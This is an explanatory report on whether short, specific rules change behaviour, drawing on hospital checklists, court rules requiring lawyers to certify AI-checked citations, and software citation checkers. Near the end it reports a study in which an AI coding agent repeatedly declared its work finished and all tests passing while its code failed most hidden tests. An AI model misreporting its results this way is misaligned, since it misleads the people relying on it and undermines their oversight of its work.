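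General principles can fail even when people have just been reminded of them. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, but this had no observable effect on their decisions compared with a control group. The reminder came shortly before the decisions, so delay is unlikely to explain the result. The code's generality might, although the experiment did not compare it with specific rules.

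### Specific rules can be longer

Specific wording is often longer. In *Can language enhance physical therapists' willingness to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations?*, Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023) studied advice from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against treatments that do patients little good. They rewrote six Australian recommendations in many ways and asked 215 physical therapists which versions they would be most and least willing to follow.

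| Change in wording | Effect on preference (scale of 0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Adding whom the advice is for and why it matters | +1.1 |
| Adding what to do instead | +1.3 |
| "Don't do X" instead of "do X" | −1.3 |
| "Don't routinely" instead of "don't" | −0.3 (not statistically significant) |

One original recommendation, 13 words long, was to avoid electrotherapy for patients with low back pain. Therapists preferred a 32-word version, which added that the treatment works no better than a placebo and that they should instead reassure patients and advise them to stay active.

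The study measured what therapists said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they do when a patient asks for electrotherapy. Fewer than half of the people who opened the survey finished it. But the preference for an alternative makes practical sense. A writer told "Don't trust AI citations" still has a reference list to complete, and "look up each title in the library catalogue" gives them a way to do it.

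Rules can be longer if there are few of them. In *The development of a guideline implementability tool (GUIDE-IT)*, a study of what family doctors want from guidelines, one doctor complained of documents with 30 recommendations and asked specialists for the five most important things to remember. Two others warned that guidelines can become too simplistic, and another struggled with complicated cases, such as when to offer breast screening to a 40-year-old with several affected second-degree relatives. A short list has to leave such cases out, so people still need somewhere to look them up.

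### The central-line checklist in Michigan

The most famous short rule list in medicine concerns central lines, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs or fluids. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause dangerous infections. In the 2000s a project in the American state of Michigan, known as Keystone, set out to prevent these infections in intensive care units. Its checklist had five items, as listed by Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*:

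1. Clean your hands properly.
2. Clean the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant.
3. Use full barrier precautions while inserting the line.
4. Prefer the vein under the collarbone.
5. Review lines and remove those the patient no longer needs.

The list is short and specific, and staff could use it at the bedside. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* (Aveling, Martin and colleagues, 2017) reports that 103 units completed the programme. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day) to zero, and the fall lasted through 15 months of follow-up.

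A median of zero means at least half of the units recorded no infections in the period, not that infections disappeared. Dixon-Woods and colleagues give a final rate of 1.4, presumably an average across the units. The original study also had no control group, so infections might have fallen anyway. Later research suggests that much of the effect was real. A randomised trial elsewhere found that infections fell faster in hospitals using the programme than the general trend would predict.

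That trial is good evidence for the whole programme, but the checklist was only one part of it. Drews, Visnovsky and Mayer (2019), in *Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control*, describe an early attempt in Spain that concentrated on the checklist alone. Infections did not fall until the hospitals adopted the full programme. This is the most direct evidence that a good list may not be enough, though it comes from comparing two stages of one project.

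The other parts of the Michigan programme dealt with obstacles that a list leaves in place. The right-hand column gives hypothetical equivalents for an office that uses AI:

| What Michigan added | Obstacle | Equivalent for AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Training, patients' stories and a comparison of infection rates between units | Staff thought some infections were inevitable | Show staff real errors from their own reports |
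| A cart holding all the supplies | A missing item tempts staff to skip a step | Pay for access to the journals that staff have to check |
| Permission to stop a colleague who skips a step | A nurse may hesitate to interrupt a doctor | Let a junior analyst hold back a report |
| Monthly infection rates for each unit | An infection appears well after the mistake that caused it | Send teams a monthly list of errors found in their work |

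Permission to stop seems especially relevant to a firm like Deloitte, where the person formatting the footnotes may be the most junior member of the team. Shaw and Nave's experiments on AI also provide some support for feedback, although they always combined feedback with payment.

The programme's organisers used pressure as well as encouragement. Each hospital had to send a letter of commitment naming its team, which included a senior manager, a doctor and a nurse. Teams could change the layout of the checklist, but the organisers strictly limited other local changes and occasionally threatened sanctions against units that fell behind. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also cite a theory that units conformed partly because they met regularly and could see what others were doing. This would fit the findings on bribery, where perceived norms mattered but the written policy didn't. Nobody has tested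 the components one by one, so it is unclear which ones a hospital or an office could leave out.

### The same rules in England

England tried to repeat Michigan's success with a national programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from 2009 to 2011 in more than 200 intensive care units. By the end, 215 adult units averaged 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, which matched Michigan's result.

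But the units joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare those in the programme with those still waiting. The waiting units improved just as quickly, as did other parts of the same hospitals where the programme did not operate. Researchers found no clear sign that the programme added to an improvement already under way.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing intensive care units and interviewed 98 staff to find out why. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices in response to the programme, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little.

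One reason is that the rules were not new in England. The Department of Health had promoted almost the same practices since 2007, two years before the programme began, so many units already knew them and some were following them. In Michigan, the checklist was new to the units. English units that were waiting to join the programme had the same rules and were improving, so the English results don't show that the five rules are useless.

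The programme also brought staff from different units together less than Michigan's had. They met for two short training events instead of a residential workshop every six months, and few joined the conference calls. Many doctors and nurses associated infection control with harsh government targets and suspected that managers would use the data against them. One consultant complained that the programme "was dumped on top of us from above". If an employer already has an AI policy, staff may similarly see a new rule list as one more instruction from head office.

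### A checklist that worked even when staff filled it in late

A study from Hamburg, *Efficacy of introducing a checklist to reduce central venous line associated bloodstream* (Wichmann, Belmar Campos and colleagues, 2018), seems to contradict the Spanish experience. The researchers trained all the intensive care staff of a large university hospital in the correct procedure, then let each team decide whether to use a checklist. Over a year, the teams used one for 1,518 central lines and did without for 2,898.

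Patients in the checklist group had 39 infections in 11,540 catheter-days, or 3.4 per 1,000. (The paper prints 3.8, but its counts give 3.4.) The other patients had 127 infections in 21,349 catheter-days, or 5.9 per 1,000. The rate was 43% lower with the checklist.

However, staff left 267 of the checklists (17.6%) partly blank, and had obviously filled in at least one after the procedure, marking every item with a single stroke of the pen. Infections were just as rare with incomplete checklists as with complete ones.

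Wichmann and colleagues suggest that knowing about the checklist may focus a team's attention even if nobody consults it at the bedside. Another explanation is that careful teams were more likely to choose the checklist. Those teams would have had fewer infections anyway, whether or not they filled in the form properly. The patients in the two groups were similar in age and severity of illness, but the teams may not have been equally careful. Because the researchers did not assign the checklist at random, the results can't show which explanation is right.

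The form with one stroke through all its boxes is a useful warning for employers, because a manager who checked only that forms were completed would have counted it as evidence of a careful procedure.

Results in surgery are also mixed. Wichmann and colleagues note that the first studies of the World Health Organization's surgical checklist found a benefit, but later data from Ontario, Canada, raised doubts about whether it helps everywhere. Hospitals with highly trained staff and good emergency support may have less to gain. They may also save patients after a mistake, so a checklist could prevent complications without visibly reducing deaths.

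### When everybody already knows the rule

A short, specific rule may not be enough to change behaviour. Hospital staff know they should clean their hands before touching a patient, but according to Drews and colleagues, they do so only about 40% of the time on average.

Changing the surroundings can help where knowing the rule does not. Staff clean their hands more often when the dispenser is easy to see and close to the room's entrance, and blinking lights on dispensers also increased use. In another study, the share of staff using gowns, gloves and masks correctly rose from 47% to 81% after researchers introduced a storage cart for the equipment with picture labels and instructions. The study compared use before and after the cart was introduced, so other changes could have contributed.

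Drews and colleagues also describe a kit for looking after central lines in which the pockets follow the order of the steps, so the nurse doesn't have to remember or consult a list. One pocket contains hand gel, and the kit includes a pen as a reminder to date the dressing. An empty pocket shows that a step is complete, which helps a nurse who returns after an interruption. Over 29 months, staff followed the procedure more closely and infections fell, again without a randomised comparison.

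However, instructions at the moment of action don't always prevent mistakes. In one study, staff reviewed the procedure for taking off protective clothing and had the instructions available while they did it, but still made a significant number of mistakes. Removing a contaminated gown without touching the outside is physically awkward, and reading about it doesn't make it easier. Similarly, a line above the "Send" button won't give someone the statistical training they need to judge an AI's analysis.

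An office could still borrow from the kit, for example by adding a field for the supporting passage next to each reference in its report template. An empty field would remind the writer to check the reference and show anyone who opens the document that the check is unfinished. Once filled in, the field would also serve as a record of the check.

### Principles for AI at work

Many employers have written rules on AI, but it is unclear how many of their employees know about them. *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) states that 75% of organisations have AI usage policies, while fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. In the Institute of Business Ethics' *Ethics at Work* survey, only 30% of employees worldwide knew of any guidelines on AI ethics, compared with 71% who knew of written standards of ethical conduct. Awareness of AI guidelines ranged from 17%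 in Japan to 68% in India. Some employees who knew of none may work for employers that have none, so the survey doesn't show how many policies go unread.

The same institute and Acteon, a training company, interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology about how their organisations guide the use of generative AI. CHECKpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026) reports that many said their organisations put little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI output. Some felt that adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. Others recognised that they had no clear way to verify what employees were doing with it.

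These accounts fit the compliance research. If an organisation celebrates how many people use AI but never asks how they checked the results, employees may come to see unchecked use as normal. Leaders who can't see whether people follow a principle also can't give them feedback on it, and feedback was a central part of the Michigan programme.

The interviews are evidence of what leaders think, and they did not measure anyone's behaviour. Acteon also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that principles are not enough. According to Learning News, it sells AI training in five short videos, each about one simple action:

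- Take a moment
- Guide it well
- Protect what's private
- Improve the answer
- Own it

The five headings are very short but not specific. "Take a moment" doesn't tell an employee when to stop or what to look for, although the video may. If a company put only the headings on a poster, employees could remember them but might not know how to follow them.

The closest experiment on AI is Bo and colleagues' test of a one-sentence disclaimer, which appeared at the right moment but didn't specify any check. The case for specific AI rules therefore depends heavily on evidence from medicine, where Shekelle's experiment is the strongest support for specific wording itself.

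### Rewriting "ensure human oversight of AI outputs"

Principles of this kind are common. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Business Ethics and Ethical AI*, for example, recommends that organisations "ensure human oversight throughout all stages of AI systems" by setting up several control points and clear responsibilities. This is reasonable advice for a board deciding how to organise a company, but it gives little help to someone who has just asked a chatbot to complete a reference list. Deloitte's team did review its AI output, so it could have claimed to follow the principle.

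A consulting firm could turn "ensure human oversight of AI outputs" into the four rules below, each with a trigger, an action and a record that someone else can inspect.

| Trigger | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| A document is about to leave the team, and an AI tool has written, completed or reformatted a citation or quotation in it | Open the cited work and find the passage that supports the sentence | The passage and its page number, in a comment beside the citation |
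| A figure from an AI tool is going into a document that someone will use to make a decision | Find the figure in the original data, or recalculate it | A link to the data and any calculation |
| An AI tool recommends a change to a live computer system | Find the instructions behind the advice and ask their owner whether they are current | The link and the owner's reply, in the request for the change |
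| Anyone finds an error or cannot complete one of these checks | Remove the claim or hold back the work, whatever your rank | An entry in a shared log with the claim, the tool and the problem |

The triggers are events people can recognise without judging the quality of the output. "When an answer looks doubtful" would be a poor trigger, because hallucinations often look normal. The rule on citations also covers reformatting because of what happened at Deloitte.

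The actions tell people what to do rather than warning them what to avoid, as the physical therapists preferred. The third would direct an engineer to the kind of outdated wiki page that misled one at Amazon. The fourth includes permission to stop, an idea taken from Michigan, and a log the team can learn from.

At Deloitte, the first rule would have exposed the invented books and the invented quotation from the judge, because there would have been no passage to copy. It might also have helped with the disputed article by Carney, because someone would have had to choose a passage that supported the report's claim, which a reviewer could then have challenged. The rule takes longer to follow than a title search. At five minutes per citation, a report with 100 citations needs more than eight hours of checking. That is reasonable for a report to a government but excessive for an internal newsletter,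 so the rule applies only to documents that leave the team.

A copied passage is better evidence of checking than a ticked box, because an honest employee will usually have to open the source to copy it. But a hurried employee could ask a chatbot for the passage and might get an invented one. A reviewer can discourage this by looking up a few passages at random. If 20 out of 100 passages were false, checking ten would expose at least one about 90% of the time. Some courts instead require lawyers to certify that they have checked their filings.

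Four rules cannot cover everything. None of them would catch an AI translation that dropped the word "not" from a contract, or a summary that left out the client's main objection. This is a good reason to keep a longer framework, where employees can look up unusual cases and find out why the rules exist. The rules themselves belong where the work happens, with the first in the report template and the third in the form for requesting a change. (Companies also write rule lists for AI agents, which don't necessarily follow them in the way people do.)

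The firm can then use the log to decide which rules to keep or add. If the log contains several mistranslations, the firm has a reason to add a rule about translation. If a check never finds an error, the output may have improved enough that the check is no longer worth the time, or people may have stopped doing it properly. The reviewer who looks up a few of the traces can tell the firm which explanation is right.

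## What happens when checking must be certified?

American courts have long treated a lawyer's signature on a filing as a promise that the lawyer has made reasonable enquiries into its contents. Since 2023, when invented cases in filings began to make news, some courts have also required an explicit promise about checking citations. Court filings are a good place to see whether such promises lead to checks, because they are usually public, opponents have a reason to look for mistakes, and judges can punish those mistakes.

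### *Mata v. Avianca*

The first high-profile incident in the federal courts was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to Chief Judge Elrod's opinion in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), an AI-generated brief for the passenger cited seven cases that do not exist. For one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, the brief named a real judge as a member of the supposed panel and gave a volume and page that belonged to a different case.

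Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had tried to check the cases. According to Judge Kevin Castel's 2023 decision on sanctions, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered that it was. It also told him that the other cases were real and could be found in reputable databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. A search of either database would have shown whether the cases existed, but asking ChatGPT again did not check its output against an independent source.

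A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases, and Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Rule 11, the federal rule on signatures, already required a reasonable enquiry before anyone signed. The signature was therefore a kind of certification, but nobody had made the enquiry.

### What the newest rules require

On 20 November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five nearby states, became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI in filings. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), which drew on court documents and Reuters, lawyers and people representing themselves must confirm that a human has checked three things before filing:

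- Every legal authority in the document exists.
- The quotations and citations are accurate.
- The decisions cited really support the arguments.

Reports leave some doubt about whether the rule covers every filing. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) described the September draft as applying to documents prepared with AI. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) describes the final rule similarly.

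The court can punish the lawyer who signed, the client or both. It can disregard the affected argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also fine the offender, order them to pay the opponent's legal costs and start disciplinary proceedings, which may end in a ban from practising before that court.

Florida's rule is shorter and has been in force since 15 June. *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026) added one clause, under which everyone who signs a filing represents to the court that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The clause applies whether or not anyone used AI. After notice and a chance to respond, the signer can face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

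Florida's clause on authorities is strict because it isn't limited to what the signer knows or believes. In the same rule, signers vouch that there are good grounds for the document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". A lawyer who searched carefully and still cited a case that does not exist has therefore made a false representation, although the court may decide not to punish it. Florida holds the signer responsible for the result but doesn't prescribe any check.

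The Tenth Circuit's rule is more specific about the check than Florida's. A human must do it, and it must include whether each decision supports the argument. Florida's rule is less clear about whether a real case with the right page number is "accurately cited" if it doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The clause on good grounds may cover that, but with the softer standard.

Other courts have different rules. *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) describes New York's rule, which requires people who plan to use AI to understand its capabilities and limitations and to make sure their submissions are accurate and free of fictitious authorities. The duty to understand AI's limitations gives a busy lawyer no definite step to take. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports a broader duty to independently verify AI-produced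 evidence as well as citations. A federal judge in Colorado requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certificate (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*). Before Florida adopted its statewide rule, its 15th Judicial Circuit had its own certificate, which named the AI program and covered factual claims.

| Court | What must be right | Who must check | Proof at the time of filing |
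|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Authorities exist, quotations are accurate, decisions support the arguments | A human | A certification |
| Florida, since June 2026 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Not specified; the signer answers for the result | The ordinary signature |
| Florida's 15th Judicial Circuit, under its earlier order | Factual claims, authorities and citations | Not specified, but the review must be independent | A statement naming the AI program |
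| One federal judge in Colorado | Text drafted by AI is accurate and citations are real | The filer or another human | A certificate signed by everyone who helped draft |

The Tenth Circuit's and Florida's rule lists are short, fairly specific and tied to the point of action, which is filing. Their weakness, shown in the last column, is that both courts accept the signer's word, as do the other two. None of the four requires anything that would be hard to produce without opening the cited case.

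Courts do ask for proof of checking once they are suspicious. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit (2025) ordered a litigant to supply accurate copies of eleven cases or explain how nonexistent ones had got into her brief. She also had to identify the AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used. She responded more than two weeks late. Law360's *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings* describes a Delaware case from the same year, in which a plaintiff's earlier filing contained false citations. The judge required the plaintiff to swear which tool had written which paragraphs and that a human had reviewed them. This oath is weaker evidence of checking than copies of the cases, and a ticked box is likewise weaker than a copied passage.

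### Signatures without checks

In August 2026 a law firm defending the insurer State Farm admitted that motions it had filed in Los Angeles contained nonexistent cases and quotations (Capriel, 2026, *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations*). CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* quotes the lawyers' statements to the court. Jacquelene Robinson, who had prepared the motions, confirmed that eight filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, as well as wrong case titles and quotations that didn't appear in the cases cited.

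Robinson wrote that she had wrongly believed the AI tool she used, Irys, was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription, which she thought "performed an internal cite check". A lawyer in that position could sign, in good faith, a promise that the citations had passed a check. She would at least have learned from the Tenth Circuit's wording that a program's check was not enough, whereas Florida's would have made her responsible for the errors without correcting her mistake about the software.

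The lead lawyer, Kenneth Katel, told the court that he hadn't known anyone had used AI. If a court had asked him to certify that no AI was used in the filings, he could have done so in good faith. The Colorado judge addresses this problem by requiring a signature from everyone who helped with the draft, including the person who typed the prompt.

In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the plaintiffs' lawyers left the checking to someone else and then failed to repair the damage. They filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later their opponents pointed out invented citations and quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the lawyers filed a corrected version and admitted that they had used AI to revise the original and had not verified its citations before filing. They attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review.

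The corrected brief removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) notes that it still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that the financial interests of fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) almost always match those of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* contains no such idea and concerns somebody's use of company money for personal benefit.

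Deleting the quotation marks made the brief harder to check. An opponent can search a decision for an exact phrase and prove within a minute that it isn't there, but must read the decision to show that a paraphrase is wrong. A lawyer correcting the brief had to do the same reading. Yet a day after filing the correction, the plaintiffs' side insisted that its authorities were real and supported its arguments, and complained that the other side should have raised the errors privately first.

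On 1 July the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, ordered the signing lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She had not yet made a finding against them. She wrote that lawyers cannot meet their duty to make reasonable enquiries by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". She asked about details that a signature does not show: what instructions the paralegal had received, which databases anyone had used, whether the paralegal's corrections had reached the final version, and whether the lawyer had read the decisions before he filed the correction.

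More signatures on a filing don't necessarily mean that more people checked it. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five of one side's lawyers had broken Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated or misrepresented authorities. Each may have assumed that another had checked, much as a clinician relied on the pharmacist to catch errors in hurried orders. People who don't check their work may also leave out the required certificate. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes a federal case in which lawyers neither reviewed their filings nor included the AI certification that the court required.

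These cases show several ways certification can fail, but they can't show how often it does. If a lawyer pauses over the certificate, looks up a case and deletes the citation, there is no court decision to record it.

### Counting the cases

The best-known count of AI hallucinations in court is a database of decisions from around the world that deal with the problem, kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. In February 2026, Elrod cited its figure of 239 cases involving lawyers in the United States and concluded that the problem was "getting worse—not better". CalMatters later gave a total of 1,922, but that figure covers the whole world and isn't limited to lawyers, so the two can't be compared to measure growth.

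Henderson reports that by November Charlotin had found fewer cases worldwide in 2026 than before, which he attributes to greater awareness of hallucinations and to better models. Both explanations are plausible, but a count of court decisions can't confirm either.

A false citation has to pass through several stages before it becomes an entry in the database. An AI tool must produce it, the lawyer must miss it, somebody must notice it after filing, and a judge must mention it in a decision that the database's compilers can find. Suppose that in one year AI tools put false authorities into 2,000 draft filings. Lawyers catch half of them, and a tenth of the rest end up in the database, which makes 100 cases. The next year the count falls to 75. Any of these changes would be enough:

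| What changed | Drafts with a false authority | Caught before filing | False filings recorded | Cases in the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 2,000 | 50% | 10% | 100 |
| The models improved | 1,500 | 50% | 10% | 75 |
| Lawyers checked more | 2,000 | 62.5% | 10% | 75 |
| Courts recorded fewer cases | 2,000 | 50% | 7.5% | 75 |

The database count could fall only because the courts recorded fewer cases, with as many false filings reaching them as before. The count could also understate an improvement. If false filings fell from 1,000 to 500 while the share recorded rose from 10% to 15%, the database would again show a drop from 100 cases to 75.

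The share of cases that get recorded is probably changing. In 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented. But it refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not alerted the court to the fabrications, according to the ABA Journal. Courts have since criticised opponents more sharply for this failure, which gives lawyers a reason to check each other's citations and should push the count up. Many cases still go unrecorded. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025) notes that judges don't mention every hallucination, and that most rulings come from state trial courts and never appear on Westlaw.

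Better models may also change which errors people notice. Elrod observes that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. If models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, new entries in the database could fall faster than the actual number of errors.

The effects of sanctions and awareness are even harder to separate, because lawyers learn about hallucinations largely by reading about colleagues who were punished for them. A fine may make one lawyer check more carefully and persuade another to stop using AI, and both would reduce the count. Decisions can also come months after filings. The *Leiske* brief dates from January and the judge's order from July, so some false filings from 2026 will not produce a decision until 2027.

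The Tenth Circuit's rule had not taken effect when Charlotin reported the worldwide decline, and Florida's had been in force for only about five months, so neither can account for much of it.

### The case for a certificate

A specific certificate makes people's duty clear. Experienced lawyers should know that a signature implies a reasonable enquiry, but people representing themselves may not, and both the Tenth Circuit's and Florida's rules also apply to them. The evidence from medicine on specific wording gives some reason to expect "check that every case exists" to work better than "make reasonable enquiries". Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, gave Reuters a related reason for the proposal. According to InternetUA's account of his comments, lawyers already have to check their filings, but the court keeps receiving AI-generated material that nobody has checked.

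It can also simplify punishment. Under Delaware's version of Rule 11, a judge must decide whether the lawyer's enquiry was "reasonable under the circumstances", so Will needed sworn accounts of who did what. Under Florida's clause, a judge who looks for the case and can't find it has already established that the representation was false. The court would still hear the signer's explanation before deciding on a penalty.

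Without a strict rule, punishing false citations can be laborious, as *Fletcher v. Experian* shows. The Fifth Circuit listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one lawyer's brief and asked her to explain them. She first replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The court sent more questions, then searched the case summaries on the websites she named and found none of the false quotations. It fined her $2,500, partly because she had not been candid. A strict rule would have made the false citations easier to punish, but the court would still have had to investigate whether she was telling the truth.

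### The case against

The Fifth Circuit had considered a certificate two years earlier. Its draft would have required every signer to state either that nobody had used generative AI or that a human had reviewed the generated text for accuracy. The Texas Lawbook published an objection that the rule was largely redundant and might cause "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about the certificate rather than the case. Many of the 13 public comments argued that existing rules already required accuracy. The court agreed and posted a reminder on its website instead of adopting the rule.

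Elrod acknowledges in the opinion that the problem then grew. This doesn't prove that the court chose wrongly, because AI use was growing everywhere and nobody knows how many of the lawyers involved would have read a new certificate more carefully than the old reminder.

Certificates about AI use also require signers to know what counts as AI, which can be difficult. Florida's 15th Judicial Circuit listed Westlaw Precision and spelling checkers among the tools that did not count as generative AI. Robinson, who thought her tool was part of Westlaw, might have concluded from such a list that she had nothing to disclose. The lawyer in *Fletcher* described her sources as free online case repositories, but two of those she named were generative AI products. Florida's statewide rule avoids this problem because it concerns only whether the citations are right. It also forbids local courts from requiring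 separate disclosures, whose varying terms had burdened lawyers working across the state.

Some lawyers thought the Fifth Circuit's proposed certificate would require too little. In an emailed public comment published by the Fifth Circuit (2024), Gary Sasso of Carlton Fields called the proposal "almost worse than no policy at all". He objected that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write the whole brief and then ask a first-year associate to check the authorities. The draft also required a human to review the legal analysis, but reviewing an argument is easier than constructing one, and a reviewer may never think of a better argument that the program missed.

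A certificate can also become boilerplate. The Fifth Circuit's sentence would have gone into a certificate of compliance that lawyers already attach to their filings, and a secretary could copy it from one brief to the next. Hospital staff and software testers became less responsive to prompts they saw repeatedly, and lawyers probably would too. Unlike a prompt, a copied sentence doesn't have to appear on the signer's screen at the moment of filing.

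The threat of a fine may not change this much. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, each takes five minutes to check and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so that checking costs $500. If 2% of unchecked briefs contain a false authority and courts punish a tenth of those, a $2,500 fine costs the lawyer who never checks an average of $5 a brief:

0.02 × 0.1 × $2,500 = $5.

On those assumptions, the penalty would have to reach $250,000 before checking paid for itself. Lawyers have other reasons to check, including honesty, their reputation and the wish to win. But by this calculation, the Tenth Circuit's power to dismiss an appeal or suspend a lawyer seems to matter more than its power to impose fines of this size. The drawback of dismissal is that a client may lose the case over a brief they never saw.

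Courts could instead raise the chance of detection, for example with software that looks up every citation when a document is filed. They could also require the signer to attach the page of each decision that supports the argument, much as the Tenth Circuit required Moore to supply copies of her cases. A lawyer who has read the decision can do this easily. Under such a rule, the *Leiske* lawyers would have had to find a page in *Perconti* that supported their claim, and *Perconti* has no such page.

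## Which checks can software do, and do AI agents follow rule lists?

A program that looks up every citation when someone files or sends a document doesn't depend on a signature, and it checks the thousandth document the same way as the first. But it can compare only what its designers gave it to compare.

### Checking a citation, step by step

Suppose a consultant is about to send a report with 100 references. A citation checker at this point of action could take each reference through four steps:

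1. Extract the reference from the document and split it into author, title, year and so on.
2. Look up the title in a catalogue and compare the details with the record found there.
3. Search the source's full text for any words that the report puts in quotation marks.
4. Compare the report's claim with the passage that is supposed to support it.

| Step | Errors it catches | What still needs a reader |
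|---|---|---|
| Extract | Entries with missing details | Entries the program has split wrongly |
| Look up | Invented works, wrong authors or dates | Real works that the catalogue doesn't list |
| Compare the quotation | Invented or altered quotations | Paraphrases, quotations out of context, sources the program can't open |
| Compare the claim | Some real sources that don't support the claim | Disputed readings, and support that depends on the whole work |

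In the Deloitte case, the second step would have caught the invented books, and the third would have caught the invented quotation attributed to the judge. The dispute over Carney's article falls under the fourth step. The third step fails if somebody removes the quotation marks, as the *Leiske* lawyers did.

Software has to look references up in a catalogue. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes the natural design as retrieving each reference's details and checking them against an index of real publications, instead of asking a model whether the reference is real. Schwartz relied on the model when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real.

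Even the first two steps are harder than they look. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and works they could not trace.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
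|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references as often as bad ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart in this test. This may be because it is designed for papers in the layout of one academic association. Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' mistakes to several causes, including badly extracted references, incomplete catalogues and difficult set-up. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

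If two of the consultant's 100 references were false, a tool with RefChecker's rates would probably flag both, along with about 50 real ones, so the consultant would have to look up about 52 references instead of 100. With HalluCiteChecker's rates, the consultant would have to look up only about 29, but the tool would probably miss one of the two false references. A consultant who took "not found" to mean "invented" would delete dozens of real sources.

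False alarms matter even more where invented references are rare. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit of biomedical papers that found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. At those rates, nearly all flags would be false. Two large AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, therefore had human reviewers check the references that their software flagged in 2026, according to *CiteAnchor* (2026). The paper argues that a checker should also show the reviewer why it flagged a reference and which records it found. The reviewer also needs a rule for deciding whether a reference is invented. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), researchers counted a reference as invented only if they found no such work, or if the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors.

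### Checking code

Programmers have used automatic checks for decades. A type check confirms, usually without running the program, that each part receives the right kind of data, so it would catch code that multiplies a customer's name by a price. A test runs the program on an input with a known answer. Many projects merge a change into the shared code only after it passes both checks and a second person has read it.

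Unlike type checks, tests can show whether a program does what the customer wanted, but only for the cases they cover and only if their author understood the request. When an AI agent writes both the code and the tests, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in both.

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents tasks on small programs in October 2026 and scored the results with tests the agents couldn't see. In the runs that included a short file of general coding rules, OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, reported in 11 of 36 steps that it had finished and all tests passed, although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. The agent's own tests did pass, but they didn't expose its mistake, which was adding a requirement that the task didn't include.

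Those 11 steps came from only four programs, and Dhuri ran each combination once, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. They are still a reason for somebody to write at least some tests from the original request, without looking at the agent's code. Reviewers also have to catch problems that no test covers, such as the outdated wiki page behind the incident at Amazon.

### A second AI model as checker

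Comparing a claim with its source requires reading, so developers often give that step to another AI model.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 200. If the second checker's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 20% of those 200, so 40 errors (4%) get through. If it misses exactly the same errors as the first, all 200 get through.

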